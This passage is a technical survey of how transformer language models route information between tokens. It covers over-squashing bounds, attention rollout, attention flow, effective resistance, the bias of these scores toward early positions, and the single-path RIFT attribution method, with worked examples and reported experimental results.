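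In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the states at different positions, using inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The average was around 0.9 in GPT-Neo-2.7B and 0.7 in Pythia-2.8B through most layers, then fell to about 0.3 near the end. Identical states that receive identical updates stay identical, so the late fall suggests that the differences had survived in a small part of each state. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but they become opposites once their shared first coordinate is removed.

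The same study trained linear probes on the last position's state to identify which document or entry in a long input contained the requested information. In both models, the probes were most accurate around layer 10 of 32, among the layers where the states were most alike. Despite this similarity, the last position had evidently received specific information from far back in the text. Arroyo and colleagues also report that many attention heads in the early layers of Gemma 7B are strongly contractive, meaning that each would on its own reduce the differences between positions. They infer that such heads are useful to the model and that residual connections and normalisation limit the damage.

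Dong and colleagues also tested whether long paths are useful. They trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points of a set. They computed predictions using only random samples of paths that passed through the same number of layers. Paths through one layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while the longest paths did little better than guessing.

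This supports the view that short paths contribute most to these models' output, but it is limited evidence about influence. A long path may contribute a small correction that is useful only when added to the other paths' contributions, and testing the path alone would miss that. The test also measured a path's length by the number of layers it enters, not the number of hops it makes between tokens.

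### The over-squashing bound

Barbero and colleagues analysed the sum over paths between tokens directly. They call the loss of sensitivity to individual input tokens over-squashing. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where information from a rapidly growing number of nodes has to fit into one fixed-size vector. Arroyo and colleagues note that researchers use it for bottlenecks both in the graph itself and in the computation more generally.

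Let *v*ᵢ be the input vector at position *i* and *y*ₙ the final state at the last position. The bound is

‖∂*y*ₙ/∂*v*ᵢ‖ ≤ *C* × (sum over all paths of the products of their edge weights)

A hop has a weight of α/β and a residual step has a weight of 1 + α/β, where α is the attention weight and β stands for the effect of normalisation. The constant *C* covers the feed-forward blocks and the remaining normalisation. The proof writes the derivative as a sum over paths, replaces every factor with its largest possible size, and adds up the results. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* shows that this sum equals a single entry in the product of the layers' weight matrices, so it can be computed without listing the paths.

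The derivation holds the attention weights fixed and treats normalisation as division by a constant. Barbero and colleagues made these simplifications to keep the formula readable, and say the same method works without them but gives a much more complicated result.

They read the bound as showing that early tokens have more opportunities to reach the final state. The last token has only one path, and the number of paths grows rapidly for earlier tokens. If every layer has the same attention weights and the constants are specially chosen, the bound tends to one for the first token and to zero for every other token as the number of layers grows. This proves that the final state becomes insensitive to the later tokens, but it proves only that the sensitivity to the first token is at most one.

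An upper bound can't show that a token has any influence, because the true value could be zero. In the example network, suppose the value matrices at ten of the middle positions turn the contribution from *s* in one direction and those at the other ten turn it in the opposite direction. (A single head uses the same value matrix at every position, but different heads could produce this pattern.) The contributions then cancel, but the bound is still 0.2 because it adds up the twenty products of attention weights and ignores the directions of the contributions.

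For the same reason, a token with a higher bound than another doesn't necessarily have more influence. A small bound would tightly limit the sensitivity under the stated assumptions, but *C* can be very large. If the feed-forward blocks contribute a factor of 2 per layer, *C* is about 270 million for a 28-layer model before the final normalisation, so the bound rules out very little.

Barbero and colleagues' copying test at least shows that distance need not be a disadvantage. They gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones with a zero at one end and asked for the digit at that end. The model was more reliable when the zero came first. When the zero came last, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300 digits. This agrees with the path sum, which favors early tokens. But the results improved considerably when the prompt included a hint to check carefully, so the number of paths can't be the whole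 explanation.

The attenuation argument therefore holds for a single path with fixed weights, where replacing a residual step with an attention hop reduces the product of attention weights. It doesn't extend to a token's total influence, because many weak paths together can carry more influence than a single strong one. The number of paths doesn't measure influence either, because the path weights sum to a fixed total and the paths' contributions can cancel.

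## Measures that add up all paths

Attention rollout, attention flow and effective resistance each combine all the paths from a token to the answer into a single score. They need only the attention weights from one run of the model, whereas measuring influence directly requires changing each token and rerunning the model. An edge weight represents the proportion of a state that passes along the edge in rollout, the most that the edge can carry in flow, and the conductance of a wire in effective resistance.

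### How each score works

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed rollout and flow in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because they could learn little about individual words from the attention weights of deep layers. They had trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". But above the first few layers the attention weights were almost uniform, probably because every state already contained information from many words.

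Rollout traces the weights back to the input. It assumes that each state is a blend of the states one layer below, in proportion to the edge weights. With *A* for a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and *I* for the identity matrix, the half-and-half edge weights and the rollout are

*W* = ½*A* + ½*I* for each layer

rollout = *W*(last layer) × … × *W*(layer 2) × *W*(layer 1)

The entry in row *t* and column *s* of this product is found by multiplying the edge weights along each path from *s* to *t*, then adding the results for all paths. The halves come from the residual connection. If attention returned a plain average *AX* of the old states *X*, the new states would be *AX* + *X*, or (*A* + *I*)*X*. Each row of *A* + *I* sums to two, so dividing by two turns its entries into proportions.

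Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, the most that each edge can carry. A token's score is the largest amount that can travel from it to the answer position if everything that enters a node along the way also leaves it. A path can therefore carry no more than its lowest-capacity edge, and paths that share an edge share its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema added this looser measure because rollout enforces exact proportions that are themselves approximations.

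Jin and colleagues added effective resistance, an idea from electrical circuits. Researchers use it in graph neural networks to bound how well information travels between two nodes, and the team at first expected it to predict a token's influence. One unit of current enters at the token and leaves at the answer position, and it divides among the edges in the way that wastes the least energy:

effective resistance = minimum of Σ *f*² / *c*

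Here *f* is the current through an edge and *c* is the edge's weight. Current can only flow forward through the layers. The score is the inverse of the resistance, so a higher score means a better connection. The resistances 1/*c* add along a single path, and the inverse resistances add across separate parallel paths.

### The scores in the example network

We can apply these recipes to the example network by treating the numbers in its table as attention weights and averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix. In layer 1, the first token *s* then has a weight of 1 on itself, and each middle token has a weight of 0.125 on *s* and 0.875 on itself. In layer 2, the answer position *t* has a weight of 0.025 on *s*, 0.02 on each middle token and 0.575 on itself.

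For *s*, rollout gives 1 × 0.025 = 0.025 through the direct path and 20 × 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.05 through the middle tokens, 0.075 in total. Flow gives 0.025 through the direct path and 0.02 through each indirect path, the smaller of its two weights, so the total is 0.025 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.425. The direct path has a resistance of 1 + 40 = 41 and each indirect path has a resistance of 8 + 50 = 58, so the inverse of the effective resistance is 1/41 + 20/58, or about 0.369.

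| Score | *s* | One middle token | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.075 | 0.0175 | 0.575 |
| Flow | 0.425 | 0.02 | 0.575 |
| Inverse effective resistance | 0.369 | 0.0196 | 0.365 |

The answer position attends to *s* only slightly more than to a middle token, 0.05 against 0.04 before the mixing. Yet *s* scores about 4 times as high as a middle token by rollout, 19 times by inverse effective resistance and 21 times by flow. Flow gives the largest ratio because it counts only the smallest weight on each path. The weak first hop of 0.125 reduces each indirect path to 0.0025 in rollout, but it has no effect in flow because the second hop has a smaller weight.

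Rollout scores sum to one over all 22 tokens, so they can serve as shares. The flow scores sum to 1.4. Each flow score is an upper limit for one token taken alone, and the tokens could not all reach their limits at once.

### Results in encoders

To check their scores against a simple measure of influence in the verb model, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a symbol for "unknown word" and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Flow had already reached 0.70 after three layers, when rollout was at 0.51. When BERT had to fill in the hidden pronoun in "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow agreed with the model's choice.

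The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. At the last layer, all three scores had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with the size of the input gradients. The strong result comes from one small model on a task in which a single word usually decides the answer. Both models were encoders without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema expected both scores to be biased towards the first tokens in a model with a causal mask.

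Flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows with up to the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the second power for rollout. On question-answering prompts of a few hundred tokens, Jin and colleagues computed rollout for all tokens of a prompt in 0.1 milliseconds, flow in about 73 seconds and effective resistance in 56 seconds.

### Why early tokens score high

Jin and colleagues worked out how the causal mask affects the scores when all edges have the same weight *c*, so that any difference between tokens comes only from their positions.

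The flow from *s* to *t* is then *c* times the number of positions from *s* to *t*, counting both ends. It can't be larger, because *s* has only that many outgoing edges that can lead to *t*. The flow reaches this limit because there is a path through each of these positions that moves there in the first layer, stays until the last layer and then moves to *t*. These paths share no edges, so each can carry the full *c*. So flow grows linearly with the distance from the answer.

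The same paths limit a token's effective resistance. In a model with *L* layers, the inverse of this resistance lies between 1/*L* of the flow and the full flow, and the inverse never falls as the token moves further from the answer. Jin and colleagues note that this makes precise the conjecture in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) that earlier tokens have lower effective resistance.

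Rollout gives every path the same weight, *c* to the power *L*, so its score is proportional to the number of paths, which grows roughly as the distance to the power *L* − 1. With three layers, the scores are as follows.

| Distance from the answer | Flow, in multiples of *c* | Rollout, in multiples of *c*³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 |

The proposition doesn't describe a trained model, because real attention weights differ from edge to edge and sum to one at each position. But a similar argument applies to flow with real weights. All flow into *t* enters through the last layer, and flow from *s* can arrive only from positions between *s* and *t*. The flow from *s* is therefore at most the sum of *t*'s last-layer attention weights on these positions.

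Jin and colleagues found that flow exactly equalled this limit in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The scores of two neighbouring tokens therefore differ by the last-layer weight on the earlier one. Softmax makes that weight positive, so the earlier token always scores higher. The flow scores also contain nothing from the other 27 layers, although the measure was supposed to take all layers into account.

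The scores follow position closely in practice. Flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models. Jin and colleagues calculated each score's rank correlation with closeness to the answer, where −1 means the earliest token always scores highest. Across all their main datasets, this correlation was between −0.96 and −0.89 for effective resistance and between −0.91 and −0.54 for rollout. For flow in Llama 3.2, it was between −0.67 and −0.55. None of the three scores predicted well what happened when the researchers replaced a token.

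The bias depends on depth. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the graph for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rollout still favoured late tokens, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers, it favoured early tokens, with a correlation of −0.66. Effective resistance favoured early tokens after only two layers.

### Collapse onto the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that in an attention-only model without residual connections, the share of rollout on the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices are bounded in size, which guarantees that every attention weight the mask allows is at least some positive number ε.

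Consider token *j*. In every layer, each later position gives at least (*j* − 1) × ε of its attention to the positions before *j*. Those positions can't contain anything from token *j*, because the mask prevents them from reading it. Token *j*'s largest share therefore shrinks in each further layer by a factor of at most

1 − (*j* − 1)ε

If ε is 0.001, the factor for token 101 is 0.9, so its share after 28 layers is at most about 6 percent. The factor for the second token is 0.999, so its share can still be as high as 97 percent. Attention weights in long texts can also be far smaller than 0.001. The theorem describes the limit of infinite depth, so it is little help in judging how far the collapse has gone in a model of ordinary size.

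Restricting attention to a window of nearby positions slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If all positions can attend to a common prefix of several tokens, the weight ends up on the prefix as a whole. If softmax is replaced with a function that can set weights to zero, the collapse is no longer guaranteed, because the proof requires every permitted attention weight to stay above zero.

Position encodings that favour recent tokens work against the collapse. One such method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty *m* from the attention score for each position of distance, so a single layer's weights fall roughly as e^(−*mx*) with distance *x*. The number of paths grows with distance at the same time, and over *L* layers the rollout is proportional, up to constant factors, to

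C(*L* − 1 + *x*, *x*) × e^(−*mx*)

This expression is largest at a distance of about (*L* − 1)/(e^*m* − 1). With 28 layers and *m* = 0.8, that is 22 positions before the answer. More layers move the peak further back, and a stronger penalty moves it closer. Rotary embeddings can have a similar but much weaker effect. In small attention-only networks trained on a retrieval task, adding layers increased the advantage of early positions with every encoding tested. The ALiBi-style penalty reduced this advantage more than rotary embeddings did.

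### How much the residual share matters

Trained language models don't collapse in this way. Their average influence is usually high at both ends of the text and lower in the middle. The proof leaves out residual connections, and rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it includes them only with a fixed share of one half. Suppose that attention instead has a share λ in each layer:

*W* = λ*A* + (1 − λ)*I*

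The example network's rollout scores change considerably with λ.

| λ | *s* | One middle token | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0175 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.0039 | 0.915 |

With λ = 1, *s* has the highest score, eight times that of a middle token. With λ = 0.5, *t* is far ahead, and *s* scores four times as high as a middle token. With λ = 0.1, *s* scores less than twice as high as a middle token. Lowering λ weakens the indirect paths most because they contain two hops and each hop is multiplied by λ.

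In a deep model the choice has a larger effect. Rollout is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the last position and goes down through the layers. In each layer the walk stays put with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise it moves to a position that the current one attends to, chosen with the attention weights as probabilities. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends on it.

If the attention weights are equal, each jump halves the remaining distance to the first token on average. With 1,000 tokens, 28 layers and λ = 0.5, the walk ends at position 1.3 on average, so most of the rollout weight is on the first token regardless of the text. In a deep model, fixing λ at 0.5 therefore gives almost the same result as leaving out the residual connection. With λ = 0.1, the walk ends at position 239 on average, and about 5 percent of the weight is still on the last position.

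### Measuring the share in each layer

Herasimchyk and colleagues measure λ instead of assuming it. For each layer, they compare the lengths of the old state, the attention output and their sum:

λ = (‖state after attention‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old state‖) / (2 × ‖state after attention‖)

This is the average of the length the attention output contributes when it is counted before the old state and when it is counted after. If the old state has length 10 and the attention output has length 2, λ is 0.17 when they point in the same direction, 0.11 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. All three values are far below one half. Since states grow longer through the network, attention in a deep layer often adds a short vector to a long one.

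Their theorem replaces the number of layers with the sum of the λ values. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier proof, the rollout on token *j* is at most

exp(−(*j* − 1) × ε × sum of λ over all layers)

With ε = 0.001 and 28 layers, this limit for token 101 is 6 percent if λ is always 1, 25 percent if it is 0.5, and 76 percent if it is 0.1. As depth goes to infinity, the rollout collapses unless this sum stays finite.

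They identify three effects on the average profile at finite depth. The causal mask moves weight towards early tokens with each additional layer, a stronger residual connection keeps weight near the end, and position encodings such as ALiBi also favour the end. The proofs require that later positions attend to later tokens on average. The models' attention patterns, averaged over many texts, very nearly satisfy this condition.

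Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory in 30 settings, pairing each of ten models (3 to 176 billion parameters) with each of three text collections. For texts of 256 tokens, they measured the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding and averaged its size over many texts at each position. They then compared the resulting profile of influence by position with the profiles from three versions of rollout. They measured the error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other.

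| Rollout | Mean error over 30 settings | In positions, for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connection (λ = 1) | 0.62 | about 158 |
| Fixed share (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | about 153 |
| Measured share | 0.09 | about 23 |

The measured share reduces the error by about 85 percent compared with either of the other versions. The fixed share is hardly better than none, as the random walk suggests. The result also holds without gradients. When the researchers set each embedding to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's score, the mean error was 0.10 with the measured share and 0.63 or 0.64 with the other versions.

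They also used the theory to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change when they multiplied all attention outputs by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, for instance, weakening attention reduced the influence of the first positions by 0.74 percentage points, not the predicted 1.21. These results are still better evidence for the theory than a close fit to existing profiles, because the researchers made the predictions without gradients from the altered models.

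The advantage over the fixed share is less consistent for longer texts. With 2,048 tokens, the measured share was still best in every model, but the margin was slight or moderate in three smaller ALiBi models (0.14 against 0.15, 0.16 against 0.18 and 0.14 against 0.20). A simpler formula for λ, which divides the length of the attention output by the sum of the two lengths, raised the mean error from 0.10 to 0.24 on one text collection, although it worked better for three of the five ALiBi models.

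These profiles describe positions, not particular words. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content-dependent part of the attention weights, and for the others they averaged the weights over many texts. Such a rollout can show that the tenth token of a text usually has more influence than the hundredth, but not which word determined a given answer. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, where the relevant facts could appear almost anywhere, a token's effect on the answer was nearly independent of its position. Both findings can be true, because differences in content within a single text can be much larger than the average difference between positions.

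### The profile of an untrained model

Chowdhury's exact formula for an untrained model, whose attention weights are nearly equal, becomes simpler for long texts. Let *x* be a token's place in a long text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. With *L* layers of attention and no residual connections, the density of influence at *x* is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*L* − 1) / (*L* − 1)!

A density of 1 means an even share. With one layer, the density is 1 throughout the text. With two layers, it is 4.6 one percent of the way through, 0.69 halfway through and 0.01 at 99 percent.

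Residual connections turn this into a weighted average over the number *r* of layers in which the signal goes through attention:

Σ C(*L*, *r*) λ^*r* (1 − λ)^(*L* − *r*) × (ln 1/*x*)^(*r* − 1) / (*r* − 1)!, for *r* from 1 to *L*

The remaining weight, (1 − λ)^*L*, belongs to the path that never uses attention, and all of it falls on the last token. The curve therefore declines from the start of the text, with a single spike at the end. Rotary embeddings don't change this shape, because rotating a random query or key gives another vector from the same distribution. Chowdhury confirmed this by removing them from the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which left the ranking of positions almost unchanged.

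Chowdhury concludes that the middle of a text has weak influence because of the architecture, and that training doesn't overcome this. In Qwen2-0.5B, the strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. But the formula applies only to equal weights, so similar profiles before and after training could have partly different causes. The retrieval experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* also suggest that training data matters, because the networks did worst in the middle only when the training examples favoured both the beginning and the end.

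The two theories of 2026 answer different questions. Chowdhury objects that measuring shares in trained models can't separate the effects of architecture and training, which is still true of current measurements. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs, with equal weights and the same λ in all layers. They add that it gives a single spike at the end instead of the broad rise found in trained models.

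### Choosing the edge weights

All the calculations so far have used attention weights for the hops, except those for models with rotary embeddings in Herasimchyk and colleagues' tests. Researchers have proposed several replacements for these weights that each include more of the layer's computation.

The simplest correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the attended position's vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. If a head puts a weight of 0.5 on a position whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on one whose transformed vector has length 2, the contributions have lengths 0.05 and 0.2, so the position with less attention contributes four times as much. The correction matters for the first token of a text, which often receives a lot of attention that has little effect.

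Lengths ignore direction, however. Suppose that three positions contribute vectors of length 3, 3 and 1, and that the first two point in opposite directions. They cancel, and the sum is just the third vector, but by length the third position has only a seventh of the total. For models with rotary embeddings, Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore use a score that depends on the sum *a* of all contributions. The score of a contribution *v* is

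‖*a*‖ − ‖*a* − *v*‖, or zero if this is negative

and they then divide by the total. In the example, the two vectors that cancel score zero and the third position receives the whole share. This corrects for cancellation within one layer. Contributions that travel along different paths and cancel only in a later layer still add up in the rollout.

Both methods cover only the attention block, but the feed-forward block can also change how much each token contributes to a state that already mixes several. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extend the length-based method to the whole layer. The feed-forward block is hard to split by token because the nonlinear function in the middle of it gives an output for a sum that isn't the sum of its outputs for the parts. They divide up the function's output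 with integrated gradients, a method that increases all inputs gradually from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way. The resulting parts sum exactly to the function's output.

They found that the feed-forward block changes the pattern of contributions, especially in certain layers. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the patterns before and after a component. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2 for the feed-forward block, and 0.27 and 0.38 for layer normalisation. Feed-forward blocks often amplified connections between parts of the same word or phrase, such as "opera" and "soap". The residual connection and normalisation around the block partly reversed its effects, so an analysis that included the block but left them out would overstate its importance.

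A fourth option is the norm of each block's local Jacobian. The Jacobian accounts for the feed-forward block, normalisation, and a token's effect on the attention weights, which the other methods hold fixed. But it describes only very small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. Reducing each Jacobian to its norm also discards information about direction, so the product of norms along a path can greatly exceed the real effect.

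Better edge weights don't remove the preference for early tokens. In Jin and colleagues' 28-layer models, effective resistance depended slightly more on position with Jacobians (correlations with closeness to the answer of −0.99 and −0.98) than with attention weights (−0.96 and −0.91). Giving every edge the same weight reproduced the Jacobian-based ranking almost exactly, so the measured weights had hardly affected it. In a four-layer model trained for a pilot study, however, the correlation was only −0.16 with Jacobians, but −0.89 with attention weights. Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how widely each position spreads its weight, since this determines how many parallel paths carry a meaningful amount, and that depth multiplies these paths.

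### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalising both scores by the "receptive field" of attention before using them on a model with a causal mask. This is easy in a network with equal weights, where dividing flow by the number of positions between the token and the answer, or rollout by the number of paths, gives all tokens the same score.

Dividing by the number of paths can overcorrect when the weights are unequal, because it counts weak and strong paths equally. In the example network, *s* has 21 paths to the answer and each middle token has one. The corrected rollout scores are 0.0036 for *s* and 0.0175 for a middle token, so the middle token appears about five times as important. But *t* attends more to *s* than to any middle token, and it also receives content from *s* through all twenty middle tokens.

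Another approach is to divide a token's score by the average score at the same position over many texts. This shows whether the token's score is unusual for its position, but not how much the token matters compared with tokens elsewhere. In many models, early tokens really do have more influence than those in the middle, and the division removes this difference along with the bias.

Normalisation also can't restore information that a score never contained. For the Qwen3 model in which flow depends only on the last layer, removing the effect of position leaves at most that layer's attention weights, which Abnar and Zuidema wanted to improve on. Jin and colleagues mention a position-independent version of flow by Metzger and colleagues (2022) but tested only the standard scores, so it is an open question whether a normalised version would predict the effect of replacing tokens.

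### Routing and the effect on the prediction

Even a rollout without positional bias would describe only how attention moves information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states this restriction, using "influence" to mean propagation in the rollout matrix, not what happens to the model's states.

Rollout therefore gives the same scores for every possible answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60 percent and "London" 30 percent, rollout puts the words that favoured Paris and those that favoured London in a single ranking, without showing which answer each word favoured. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the same limitation for image classifiers, where rollout estimates each image patch's contribution to the final state regardless of which class the model chooses.

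*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a new method that manipulates attention and measures the change in the output. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. On a set of images, the figures were 43.6 and 65.5, and rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. The new method's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt rollout to models that generate text, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

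Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, raise the same objection to theories of position bias that rely on rollout. They instead use layer conductance, which measures how much of the predicted token's score depends on the state at each position in a given layer. To compute it, they raise the input embeddings gradually from zero to their real values and add up the effects that pass through that state. They applied it to four language models, sliding a ten-word window along the text so that every word appeared in every position in the window.

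In the early layers, the last fifth of the positions accounted for about 30 to 40 percent of the total, where an even split would give 20 percent. This share rose with depth until nearly all of the total was at the last position. The first fifth accounted for more than 25 percent in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, but less in later layers.

The rise towards the end of the text doesn't contradict the rollout theories. A model computes its next-token prediction only from the final state at the last position, so at the last layer all the influence comes from that position, even if the decisive information came from the first word. The rise therefore partly reflects information moving to the last position. The early layers give a better picture of the influence of input tokens. In those layers, both ends of the window stand out in two of the four models, much as in the gradient profiles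 of Herasimchyk and colleagues. Windows of 50 words gave similar results, with a clearer dip in the middle. The profiles were also almost identical for natural and randomly shuffled text, with correlations above 0.99, so they too describe the influence of positions and can't be used to identify the words behind a particular prediction.

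## Measures that follow the strongest path

A single-path measure scores a token using only the best path from it to the answer. Jin and colleagues proposed one in October 2026 and called it RIFT, short for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers. In their first experiments, the resistance of the best path predicted a token's influence, but effective resistance didn't.

### Resistance along one path

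RIFT uses the same half-and-half edge weights *c* as rollout and adds up the resistances 1/*c* along each path:

resistance of a path = 1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂ + … + 1/*c*_L

RIFT score = 1 / (smallest resistance of any path from the token to the answer)

In the example network, the direct path from *s* to *t* has a resistance of 41, and each of the 20 two-hop paths has a resistance of 58. RIFT counts only the direct path, so *s* scores 1/41, or about 0.024. The strongest path from a middle token has a resistance of about 51, so *s* scores only 1.25 times as high as a middle token, compared with 19 times as high under effective resistance.

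A 28-layer model has far too many paths to check one by one, but an algorithm can find the best one by working back from the answer. Let *B* be the smallest resistance from a node to the final state at *t*. After the last layer, *B* is 0 at *t* and infinite everywhere else. For each earlier row, the algorithm computes

*B*(*j*) = smallest value, over all positions *i* that can read *j*, of 1/*c*(*i*, *j*) + *B*(*i*)

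where *B*(*i*) is the value one layer higher. In the example network after layer 1, *B* is 40 at *s*, 50 at each middle token and 1.74 at *t*. At the input, *s* can either stay where it is, for 1 + 40 = 41, or hop to a middle token, for 8 + 50 = 58. The smaller number is its resistance.

The result is exact because the best path from any node must continue along the best path from the next node. One sweep through the layers scores every token, and recording the choices also gives the path itself. On the prompts in the study, this took between 0.9 and 3.4 milliseconds.

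### What a hop costs

If a position's attention weight on itself is *a*, its residual step has a resistance of 2/(1 + *a*), which is always between 1 and 2. A hop with an attention weight of *a* has a resistance of 2/*a*, which is at least 2 and rises to 20 for a weight of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01.

An additional hop therefore replaces a short edge with a longer one, but two strong hops can still have a smaller total length than one weak hop. Suppose a prompt contains the record "river: M", and the answer position gives 0.1 of its attention to "river" and 0.2 to "M". In an earlier layer, "M" gave 0.3 of its attention to "river". The direct path from "river" has a hop of length 20, plus a residual step of length 1 or 2 in the layer where the other path makes its extra hop. The two hops through "M" have a total length of 6.7 + 10 = 16.7. If the remaining residual steps have the same length on both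 paths, RIFT chooses the path through "M".

Other rules for scoring a path treat the extra hop differently. The widest-path rule scores each path by its weakest edge and chooses the path with the highest score. For "river", this is also the path through "M", whose weakest edge is 0.1 after halving, compared with 0.05 for the direct path. A multiplicative rule scores each path by the product of its edge weights. It chooses the direct path, whose product is at least 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, over the path through "M", whose product is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015.

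In the example network, the three rules give these scores:

| Rule | *s*, direct path | *s*, each two-hop path | One middle token | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.365 |
| Widest path | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.575 |
| Multiplicative | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0175 | 0.575 |

RIFT gives a two-hop path from *s* 71 percent of the direct path's score. Scoring each path by its weakest edge gives 80 percent, while multiplying the edge weights gives only 10 percent. None of these rules favours early tokens just for having more paths. If all edges had the same weight, every token would get the same score under each of them.

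The multiplicative rule comes from research on tabular data. Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, trained transformers whose inputs were groups of related columns, such as the soil types in a forest survey. They trained a second model, with one head per layer, to imitate the original and searched it for the path whose attention weights had the largest product. To find the second most important group, they removed the first from the start of the graph and searched again. They aimed for explanations that were plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model, a lower standard than predicting what happens when an input changes.

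### The replacement experiment

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on Qwen3-1.7B, its base version before instruction tuning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Most of the prompts were synthetic. These prompts listed records such as "river: M" along with background prose and asked for a letter. In a one-step lookup, the key leads directly to the letter. In a two-step lookup, it leads to a word that leads to the letter. In a third task, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first. The other prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, with one-word answers.

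For each prompt, the researchers scored twelve tokens: words that lead to the answer, words from other records or sentences, and filler. They replaced each token with another of the same kind (for example, a letter with an unused letter) and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer over a fixed wrong letter. For the Wikipedia questions, they instead measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They did this twice with different replacements, averaged the sizes of the two changes, and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and each score.

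After exploring 192 prompts for each of the two smaller Qwen3 models, they froze the code, sample sizes and success criterion before measuring any effects in 576 new prompts, divided into nine datasets of 64. To succeed, RIFT had to beat token distance (a score that is higher for tokens closer to the answer), rollout and attention flow in every dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval above zero.

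RIFT outperformed the standard scores in all 27 comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88. Its average correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the datasets, while none of the three standard scores exceeded 0.37 on any dataset. The averages for each task were as follows.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
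| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The measured effects are noisy, because replacing "M" with "K" may not change the answer as much as replacing it with "T". The effects of two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's scores correlated with the effect of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77 to 96 percent of that agreement. There is still room for improvement, since a perfect score would correlate with the average effect of two replacements at an estimated 0.86 to 0.91.

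Much of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. In the synthetic tasks, a score based only on whether each token belonged to a relevant record would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among tokens outside those records, whose effects were small, RIFT's correlation was between 0.19 and 0.33. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT did better than the equivalent score, which marked only the answer word and nearby words from the question. It also ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts. For example, it correctly ranked "monkey" first for a question about what type of animal was said to be piloting a boat.

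Rollout is probably not always as weak as it was here. Jin and colleagues cite an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and interventions in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), and they attribute the lower agreement in their own study to the fact that relevant records could appear anywhere in the prompt. Rollout also matched or beat RIFT on two synthetic datasets when they measured the response to a tiny change in a token's embedding instead of replacing the token. A gradient adds up the contributions of all paths, so an all-path measure should do best on this test.

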